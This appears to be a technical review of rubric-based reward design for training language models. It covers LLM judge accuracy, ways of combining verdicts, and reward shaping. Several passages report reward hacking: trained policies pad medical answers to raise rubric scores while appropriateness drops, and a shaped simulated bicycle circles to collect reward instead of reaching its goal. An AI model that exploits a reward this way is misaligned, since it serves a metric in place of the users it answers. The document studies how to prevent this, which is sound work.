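In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a constitution that explains the company's reasoning. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that AI models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways" (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic (2026) compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgement instead of following rigid checklists. The company also wants Claude to find the best action in situations that rules would not anticipate, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions.

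The constitution is long despite the change, running to 84 pages according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It also has a broader role in training than the 2022 principles did. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* quotes the company's explanation that Claude uses the text to write training conversations and example answers as well as to rank possible responses.

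OpenAI moved in the same direction in October 2026, when it reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had described the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version had separate sections on conversational style and formatting, which OpenAI said would make answers clear and usable. The October version dropped much of the detailed style guidance but kept firm boundaries. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It also said it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

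The experiments support part of this shift. Kundu and colleagues showed that large models can apply a general aim to problems that nobody listed, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones they tested. Kyrychenko and colleagues' results suggest that developers can remove many principles from a constitution with little loss in performance. Keeping a few firm rules also fits the evidence, since specific principles worked best for the behaviour they covered.

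Relying on broad values has less support when those values conflict. The judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues were strong models for their time, but they still interpreted the same rules differently. OpenAI makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the other values, which gives some guidance on priorities, but a model must still decide what a person intends.

None of these experiments tested whether explaining the reasons for a principle improves behaviour, which is the central idea of both companies. A direct test would train one policy on a set of principles, a second on the same principles with reasons, and a third on the same principles with examples of equal length in place of the reasons. Without the third policy, any gain from adding reasons might come from the extra detail. Judges who had seen none of the three documents would then compare the policies on situations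 the documents do not mention.

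## Having each criterion judged correctly

A criterion affects training only through the judge's verdicts, and each verdict can be wrong. If a judge is right about each rubric item 92% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets every item right is 43% for a ten-item rubric (0.92^10) and 8% for a thirty-item one.

The best judges could plausibly be right 92% of the time. Two such judges with independent errors would agree on 85% of items. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded answers on 454 medical rubric items, and each pair agreed on 84% to 91% of them. If the models share errors, their true accuracy is lower than this agreement suggests.

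### Random errors and errors in one direction

A weighted sum can rank two responses correctly even if some verdicts are wrong. Suppose one letter to the landlord meets 70% of the items, another meets 50%, and all items count equally. The table shows how a judge with 92% accuracy would rank the two letters.

| Number of items | All verdicts on one letter right | Better letter ahead | Tie | Worse letter ahead |
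|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 84.8% | 11.4% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 8% | 98.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

With thirty items, the judge makes at least one mistake on most letters but almost always ranks the pair correctly, because random errors partly cancel. This cancellation protects the ranking much less when a rule requires several criteria to be met at once.

When a judge's errors all favor one response, adding items doesn't cancel them out and can make the wrong result more certain. Suppose a plain letter meets 60% of the items and a confident-sounding one meets 50%. The judge makes no mistakes about the plain letter but wrongly credits the confident one with a third of the items that letter misses, which raises its expected score to 67%. The worse letter then wins 54% of the time with ten items, 79% with thirty and 97% with a hundred.

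Asking the same judge again doesn't remove such errors. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made essay scores more stable but not more accurate. Different judges also often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three low-cost language models with Jev, a classifier that outputs only a probability for each permitted verdict. On criteria with rating scales, the language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. The median verdict of the three language models was never clearly more accurate than that of the most accurate single judge.

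### One call or many

A judge can check the whole rubric in one call or each item in a separate call. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) summarizes earlier findings as showing that separate calls tend to help and complex rubrics tend to hurt. Both findings come from *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), which tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

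Separate calls helped most when the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer had followed each part of an instruction. Huynh and colleagues ranked the answers by their share of "yes" verdicts and compared the ranking with one from human experts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Separate calls raised GPT-4o's agreement with the experts from 0.17 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.17 to 0.45. In a single call, both judges leaned heavily towards "yes".

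Separate calls made less difference to essay scores. They raised agreement with human raters on 12 of 13 criteria for Llama but only 8 of 13 for GPT-4o, mostly by a few hundredths.

The evidence about complexity is weaker. On an essay task with complicated instructions for an overall score, GPT-4o's scores mostly agreed better with people's when it scored separate qualities instead. On two tasks with simpler instructions, its overall scores usually agreed better. Llama's overall scores agreed better even on the complicated task. The three tasks also differed in other ways, and the comparison did not vary the number of criteria.

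*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging all criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. A 3-billion-parameter judge became more lenient, by an amount that depended on the criterion's position in the list. The effects were smaller for a 20-billion-parameter judge.

More recent models show little overall difference in accuracy between judging one criterion at a time and judging the whole rubric at once. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash make 5,003 decisions both ways on nine sets of human-labelled data. Only four of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference. Reading the whole rubric helped two judges by about six points on a set of learner essays and hurt one judge on each of two other sets by about five points. Without the essays, the overall differences were between -0.7 and 1.2 points, small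 enough to be chance.

Although accuracy was equal, changing the method altered 12% to 24% of the verdicts, while rerunning the same whole-rubric calls altered 7% to 14%. A developer who switches methods partway through an experiment could therefore mistake the changed verdicts for an effect of the new criterion. Changing the judge's version carries a similar risk. Sunkavalli found that an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

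Grading several answers in one call is riskier because each answer can affect the verdicts on the others. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had small models grade unrelated texts in batches of 25. On two of the tasks, reshuffling the batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, although average accuracy barely changed. They recommend grading ambiguous cases one at a time.

None of these studies lengthened a rubric step by step while keeping the tested items the same. Rao and Callison-Burch's nine data sets averaged only two to ten criteria per answer, so their result is weak evidence about rubrics with thirty or fifty. A developer could test the effect of length by taking ten items with trusted labels, judging them alone, and then judging them again at random positions in lists of 20 and 40. If accuracy falls, judging a few items per call is a possible compromise.

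### What another item costs

Separate calls raise the cost by less than they raise the number of requests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge generates, including its reasoning, and the judge generates text for every criterion either way. The cost difference grows with longer rubrics. For Gemini, separate calls cost 1.3 times as much with two criteria per answer and 2.5 times as much with ten.

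The choice of judge affects cost far more. Plesner and colleagues measured the cost of grading medical answers with an average of 11.6 criteria each. Claude Opus 4.6, with one criterion per call, cost $133.20 per 1,000 answers. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, cost $0.45 with up to three criteria per call. Most of the difference came from the price per token (a word or part of a word), since Opus used only 1.44 times as many tokens as Gemma under matched settings.

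One of their training runs grades about 96,000 answers, which would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. At the average cost per criterion, one more would add about $1,100 with Opus or $4 with Gemma. With a cheap judge, the main burden of adding a criterion is therefore writing and checking it.

### Criteria that are hard to judge

In *Autorubric* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by AI research tools against 931 criteria. The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. In a separate test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini recognized 70% of the answers labelled as too brief but only 14% of those labelled as too long. If other judges have the same weakness, a criterion meant to discourage padding will often miss padded answers.

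Judges can also mark a criterion as met when they find the fault it forbids. Han and Kim tested a medical criterion that an answer meets only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer had failed because it asked follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met. It is safer to ask the judge whether the fault occurred and have a program subtract the points.

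Some criteria give the judge nothing to check an answer against, and a language model may not notice this. Aich and colleagues introduced this fault into 60 rubrics and asked a model to name it, but the model did not identify it in any of them.

Disagreement between judges can reveal an unclear criterion, but removing it doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. Han and Kim had five models from three companies apply the same rubrics, found the parts the models disagreed on most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those parts. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is perfect. Rewriting an equal number of other parts left agreement almost unchanged, at 0.572.

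The judges' agreement with human experts did not improve (change of -0.007, 95% confidence interval -0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogue, the rewriting did not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

In the landlord letter, for example, judges might disagree about whether "within 14 days" meets the item that asks for a payment date. Rewriting the item to require a calendar date will make the judges agree, but a housing adviser might have accepted "within 14 days". Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

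### Training with an imperfect judge

Plesner and colleagues found that a cheap and fairly inaccurate judge can still train a good policy. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks, with 12 judges in the medical experiments. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored the trained policies. The table gives each judge's agreement with these three models on hard medical tasks and the scores of the policies it trained.

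| Training judge | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The two Gemma judges produced equally good 8B policies, although their agreement with the reference models differed by six points. Two other judges left some policies worse than they had been before training. LFM2, the least accurate judge, did this to the two smaller policies, and the smallest ended up writing answers about one token long. Qwen3 8B did it to all three, even though it agreed with the reference models on 77% of verdicts, and Plesner and colleagues could not explain why.

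Agreement is therefore useful for ruling out very weak judges but cannot guarantee a judge will work. When Plesner and colleagues left out the Qwen3 8B judge, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of judge, while how consistently a judge repeated its own verdicts accounted for almost none. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy captured 82% of the available improvement on average, but only 46% on the mixed set of hard and easier medical tasks. Always using Gemma 4 26B captured 95%, although the researchers chose that model after seeing the results.

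The random-error calculation helps explain the tolerance for errors. Plesner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on coding tasks in which flipping up to 20% of test results at random lowered performance by only about one point. But real judges' errors are not random, and it is still unknown which ones matter for training.

Several conditions limit the result. The policies had at most eight billion parameters and trained for only about 50 to 100 steps, so they had limited time to learn to exploit a judge's errors. The study had no controlled repeat runs, so small differences may be due to chance. No policy trained with any of the three reference models as its judge, so the study can't show that a cheap judge matches the best one.

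The final scores also came from rubrics, so they would miss any harm the criteria didn't cover. In the legal and financial runs, average answer length rose from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, the limit cut off 35% to 96% of answers. The study did not establish whether the added text was useful or padding.

A developer can apply the result by comparing two or three inexpensive judges on a labelled sample, running a short training trial with each, and comparing the quality of the trained policies on held-out data.

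### Choosing which items to judge

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, reduce the number of verdicts instead of the cost of each one. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, adapts a statistical model from educational testing. It assumes that each answer *i* has a single underlying quality, *zᵢ*, and that each item *j* has a difficulty, *bⱼ*, and a discrimination, *aⱼ*, which measures how sharply the item separates better answers from worse ones. The probability that an answer meets an item is

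$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer whose quality equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it. A neural network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the item's wording. The method then finds the quality that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average, and uses that quality as the reward in GRPO. As the policy changes, new verdicts update the network.

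Suppose three items have difficulties of -1, 0 and 1, a discrimination of 1 and equal points. Two letters each meet two of them, so an ordinary rubric gives both a reward of 0.67. If quality has a standard normal distribution, Rubric Response Theory gives 0.34 to the letter that misses the hardest item and 0.25 to the one that misses the easiest. The second reward is lower because missing an item that most letters meet is stronger evidence of a poor letter.

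The same model identifies which item to judge next. The information that an item provides about quality is

$$I_j(z_i) = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u_{ij})^2}{P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})}, \qquad u_{ij}=a_j(z_i-b_j)$$

where φ is the normal density. With a discrimination of 1, an item that an answer has a 50% chance of meeting provides 0.64 units of information, while one with a 98% chance provides about 0.12. The method adds up each item's information across all sampled answers, judges the most informative item, updates its estimates of quality and repeats until it reaches a set number of items.

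Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four data sets with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science. When only half the criteria were judged, their method's average was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO's average with all criteria judged.

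The reduction in verdicts is more impressive than the gain in score. Each condition had only one training run, and the outcome was the share of rubric criteria met, not an independent measure of quality. Learning each item's discrimination also did little to improve the prediction of verdicts. The full model scored 79.5 on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and a version that gave every item the same discrimination scored 79.4.

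The assumption of a single quality fails when criteria compete, as completeness and brevity often do. The model also assumes that verdicts are independent once an answer's quality is known. If a judge favours confident answers on every item, the model will count that preference as quality. Selecting items by information may also leave essential ones unjudged, because an item that nearly every answer meets, such as a ban on threatening the landlord, provides little information. A developer should have the judge check essential items every time and use the selection method only for the rest.

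## Combining the verdicts into one score

Even when the judge gets every verdict right, the rule that combines them can reward the wrong answers. Most developers use a weighted sum. If the policy becomes slightly more likely to meet criterion *i*, its expected reward rises in proportion to

$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A criterion adds the same number of points to the score whether it is easy or hard to meet. The policy therefore raises its score fastest by learning to meet the easiest criteria, and those points can make up for an important criterion it misses.

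A longer list of criteria offers more easy points. Suppose a landlord letter earns 5 points for stating the law correctly, which is difficult for the policy, and 1 point for each easy item. With five easy items, a letter that gets the law wrong can earn at most 50% of the reward, and with 25 it can earn up to 83%.

### A policy that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in medicine. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with rubrics of about 20 to 30 items, and the reward was the weighted sum of the verdicts. They then scored the policy on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score uses detailed criteria written for each conversation, much like the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria, written by practising clinicians, about whether the answer makes the right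 decision for the user.

Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that conversation. One of those criteria is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

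The size of the fall depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the figures above, and its verdicts matched physicians' labels almost as well as other physicians' verdicts did (0.62 against 0.65). When a model from the same family as the training judge did the scoring, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. But scores fell under every judge that scored these criteria. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna compared whole answers without a rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide, respectively.

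The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 100:

- Naming a relevant item without explaining it gained 7.3 points.
- Adding a needless high-risk test gained 0.3 points.
- Deleting the key advice cost 0.9 points.
- Paraphrasing the answer gained 1.1 points.

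Deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than rewording the answer did. If the effects are additive, an answer that loses its key advice but names one extra item would score 6.4 points higher than the original.

### Requiring criteria to be met together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it. Let *qᵢ* be 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *Wₖ* be the total weight of the criteria in group *Iₖ*, counting penalties as positive. The reward is

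$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 1 only when every *q* in the group is 1, so a single failure loses the whole group's weight. If the policy complies with each criterion independently with probability *pᵢ*, a small increase in one of these probabilities raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\ j \neq i} p_j$$

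When a group of criteria counts only if the answer meets all of them, the average gain from meeting one criterion is the group's share of the total weight multiplied by the chance that the answer meets the rest of the group. Suppose a group has five equally weighted criteria, four that the policy meets 90% of the time and one that it meets 10% of the time. Under a weighted sum, meeting any one of them adds 20% of the group's weight to the score. Under grouping, meeting the hard one adds 66% on average, and meeting an easy one adds 7%.

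The full method, ProRubric, also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description. The description ends in a failure clause, a sentence naming an error, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. The judge reads the description and gives one verdict per group.

In one training prompt, someone has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the prompt's 32 items into four groups: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). The reward is still a weighted sum, so an answer that fails to recognize the emergency can earn 75% of it. Explaining causes counts twice as much as recognizing the emergency only because the original items about causes had more total weight. Adding items to a group also increases its weight,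 so a developer should set the groups' weights directly.

### What changed the result and what did not

The researchers trained further policies with one change at a time. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the untrained model.

| How the reward was computed | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
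| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original wording, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original wording, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Everything rewritten as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and also raised coverage. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped. Reweighting did not help either, although it tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave duplicates and formatting items no weight. Critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the list, so if all criteria had started with equal weights, the reweighting would have given the critical ones about 38% of the available points, with the rest still available from other criteria.

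The table doesn't show which alternative to the weighted sum is best. The standard deviation of appropriateness between runs of the same method was as high as 3.6 points, larger than most of the gaps between the alternatives. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which could be chance. A version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, so all-or-nothing scoring isn't essential.

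All these policies remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Even with rewritten groups, answers averaged 9,800 characters, because adding material could still complete another group. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points with rewritten groups and 0.8 with the original wording grouped. The derivative suggests this is because deleting the advice doesn't lower the score further when an answer already fails something else in the group.

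Using a single group gave about two thirds of the sets of eight answers identical rewards, so GRPO could learn nothing from those sets. Eight independent answers would tie that often if each had about a 5% chance of passing.

With a moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy trained on rewritten groups scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the policy trained on a sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. A stronger penalty brought the sum-trained policy's appropriateness score back up to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the policy from learning.

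Adding one criterion to the summed list helped about as much as grouping the list. The criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. It raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 without lowering coverage, which fits the explanation by Mahmoud and colleagues that rubrics omit important failures. Adding the criterion to the rewritten groups raised appropriateness to 43.1, so a better list and a better rule for combining verdicts can each improve the result.

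However, the added criterion had the advantages of carrying between a sixth and a third of the total weight and asking for nearly the same things as the clinicians' criteria. The training judge also applied it mainly as a check on length, marking it unmet for 54% of the original answers, 82% of those padded with rubric terms and 57% of those missing their key sentence.

Fine-tuning the same model on example answers avoided the fall altogether. Each example was the highest-scoring of six answers under a rubric. The resulting model scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about 35 on coverage, though it lost 5.7 points on a multiple-choice medical test. A rubric may be safer for choosing among a few existing answers than for rewarding thousands of new ones, but the quality of the example answers could also explain the result.

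### Why the effect differs between subjects

The researchers repeated the comparison in four subjects, using the same four general criteria for appropriateness in each. The first two columns of numbers show the change in appropriateness after training. The last two show how edits to the untrained model's answers changed the summed reward.

| Subject | Weighted sum | Rewritten groups | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance |
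|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | -28.9 | -15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | -11.2 | -3.7 | -0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | -7.1 | -0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The largest fall was in medicine, where naming items earned the most points. In science, an item might require a derivation, so naming a term earned nothing, but correct, unrequested material still earned points. The improvement in writing remains unexplained. Writing rubrics were about as long as the medical ones, with 27 to 32 criteria, so a long summed list does not always make answers worse.

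In science, it's also less clear whether the answers got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in almost every pair it decided, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed those qualities differently. On ResearchQA, where the goal is to cover many points, the sum scored 62.9, slightly higher than the 61.1 for rewritten groups.

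### Giving one score with the list in view

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum of separate verdicts explicit aggregation. They weighted essential items at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer and the whole rubric, then gives one rating from 1 to 10. This method had the strongest results overall in their medical and science experiments. They found that fixed weights give more control but can be brittle and hard to tune.

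*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same advantage on both of its medical measures, and again with an 8-billion-parameter policy, whose appropriateness was 47.6 with one overall score and 29.5 with the sum. Unlike a fixed sum, a judge giving one score can take into account that 30 small successes don't make up for a missed emergency.

The list of criteria is still useful when the judge gives only one score. In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained on overall ratings without a rubric scored 23.9% on HealthBench. A policy trained with a judge that was given a rubric scored 32.0%, even though the model that wrote the rubric had no reference answer. In another comparison, with four judges, the rubric added 0.1 to 4.7 points, with the largest gain for the smallest judge.

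Combining the verdicts into one score makes it harder to see what the policy is learning. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for comparing answers on one criterion at a time, because differences on other criteria can cancel or reverse the preference on the one that matters. This is a fair objection to overall scores, but it also applies to weighted sums, as the tie between letters B and C showed. A developer who trains on one score can still collect separate verdicts on a sample of answers to see which criteria the policy is improving on.

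### Criteria that depend on one another

A plain sum of the verdicts doesn't account for criteria that make sense only if the answer meets another one. For example, credit for using evidence well should depend on the facts being right, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caution should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of link a prerequisite and the second an activation.

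Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark these links in each rubric before training. It then reduces the credit or penalty for a criterion when the criterion it depends on is probably unmet:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here *pᵢ* is the judge's score for criterion *i*, from 0 to 1, and Pa(*i*) is the set of criteria it depends on. *λ* is the share of its credit a criterion keeps if one it depends on is certainly unmet. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

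Lv and colleagues trained two policies three times with each rule and tested them on medical dialogue, writing and legal reasoning. Hard gating uses the same links but removes all credit when a required criterion is unmet.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B, average score | Llama 3.1 8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Sum with conditions written into the items | 69.9 | 70.4 |
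| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the conditions into the items themselves, as in "cites evidence for a claim that is correct", gave about half of GEAR's gain without a new formula. The links between items have to be meaningful, because randomly rewiring them lowered the score on medical dialogue to 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7.

Hard gating probably did badly because one wrong verdict can remove credit the answer has earned. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 23% of the credit for dependent criteria whose requirements the answer had met, while GEAR kept 65%. All-or-nothing groups may have worked better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* because the judge gave one verdict for each group, so errors on separate items could not compound.

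The two studies also measured different things. Lv and colleagues' benchmark scores mostly reflect how many rubric criteria an answer meets, and in the other study that kind of score rose while appropriateness fell. Lv and colleagues have better evidence from a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers. Excluding ties, people preferred GEAR's answer to the plain sum's in 73% of pairs. They judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether the content was correct.

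### Why equal weights can have unequal influence

Some judges give a degree of confidence for each criterion instead of a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that with such judges, equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. They define a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If a judge scores polite and impolite answers far apart, but legally accurate and inaccurate ones close together, politeness has the larger gain and more effect on the total. For one judge, Mistral-7B, gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

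Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the rankings worse. The share of answer sets that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used the true labels. A small gain often means that the judge can hardly tell good answers from bad ones on that criterion, so dividing by it magnifies the noise. Fan and colleagues instead cap how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers' scores, which gave better rankings than the other rules they tried.

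When the confidence scores were converted to yes-or-no verdicts, only 31.4% of the sets were ranked entirely correctly, partly because many answers tied. Confidence scores can therefore help distinguish similar answers during training. But the correct ranking in this test was based only on how many criteria each answer met, so the test can't show whether meeting more criteria made an answer better.

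Graded scores can also have too little influence on the total. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a similarity measure on which an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. The paper's method spreads such scores out within each set of answers before adding them.

### When to sum, group, gate or score as a whole

The table applies four rules to the original verdicts on the landlord letters to show how much the choice of rule matters. The grouped version pairs the amount with the payment date, and the address with politeness. The gate gives no reward to a letter that omits the amount. The last rule treats the amount as a strong prerequisite for the payment date, with *λ* set to 0.2.

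| Rule | Rewards of A, B, C, D | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | -1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Two groups | 0.20, 0, 0.20, 0.80 | -0.33, -1.00, -0.33, 1.67 |
| Gate on the amount | 0, 0.50, 0, 0.80 | -0.95, 0.51, -0.95, 1.39 |
| Date depends on amount | 0.20, 0.50, 0.26, 0.80 | -1.02, 0.25, -0.76, 1.52 |

Grouping ranks letter B last, even though B states the amount and A and C do not. B gets no credit for the amount because it sets no payment date. The gate and the prerequisite both rank B above C, as the tenant would want.

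A weighted sum suits criteria that are each useful on their own, such as the points a literature review should cover. It is also the easiest rule to inspect. It works badly when the list mixes a few decisive requirements with many that an answer can meet just by mentioning a topic.

Grouping suits requirements that are of little use separately, such as the steps of an emergency referral. The judge should give one verdict per group, and each group should be small enough that some sampled answers pass and others fail. If almost no answers pass, partial credit provides more training signal.

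A gate is appropriate when failing a requirement makes the rest of the answer worthless or dangerous. Gates should be rare and easy to judge, since one wrong verdict can cancel the whole reward. If most answers fail the gate, halving their reward instead of removing it preserves the differences between them. When only one item depends on a condition, the simplest option is to write the condition into that item.

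Having the judge read the full list of criteria and give one overall score suits answers whose quality depends on emphasis, order or length. It is also a sensible first alternative when adding up scores from a long list produces padded answers, because it doesn't require grouping the criteria or linking them to each other. One or two separate pass/fail checks could protect requirements that the judge must not trade off against others, though none of these studies tested that combination.

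The editing test takes little compute for any rule. The developer deletes the key advice from a few dozen good answers, adds needless material to others, and compares the rewards with those for paraphrases. If deleting the advice lowers the reward no more than paraphrasing changes it, the rule gives little reward for including the advice, and the trained model is likely to neglect it.

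## Adding reward terms in reinforcement learning

A developer may add a reward term to make a policy learn faster or to make it behave differently. For a walking robot, a point for every step towards the destination gives feedback long before the robot arrives, while a penalty for energy use changes which way of walking earns the most reward. In reward shaping, developers add a term only to speed up learning, and the main danger is that it also changes what the policy learns.

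### Terms that speed up learning

A robot acts many times before it finishes a task. At each step it is in some state *s*, takes an action, moves to a new state *s'* and receives a reward. A discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The developer gives each state a potential, Φ(*s*), which is higher for more promising states. Each move then earns an extra

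$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem this form solves. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move loses 1 point, and riding from the last position to the goal earns 100. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1. Riding forward and back then gains 1 point each time, so a bicycle that keeps doing this and never reaches the goal can collect more points than one that does.

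Giving each position a potential 3 points higher than the one before removes this gain, because a move back now loses the 3 points that the move forward added. Riding forward and back loses 2 points in total, the same as without shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported making this mistake with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

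The guarantee follows from adding up the extra rewards over an episode of *T* steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only -Φ(*s*₀) remains. The policy can't affect the starting state, so the extra rewards change every policy's total by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the developer knows more about the environment, any other added term might change the best policy.

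Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can give learning a head start but cannot add a requirement. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates of each action's value. A preference for low energy use added this way would leave the best policy as wasteful as before. A developer who wants different behaviour needs an ordinary reward term and has to accept that it changes which policy is best.

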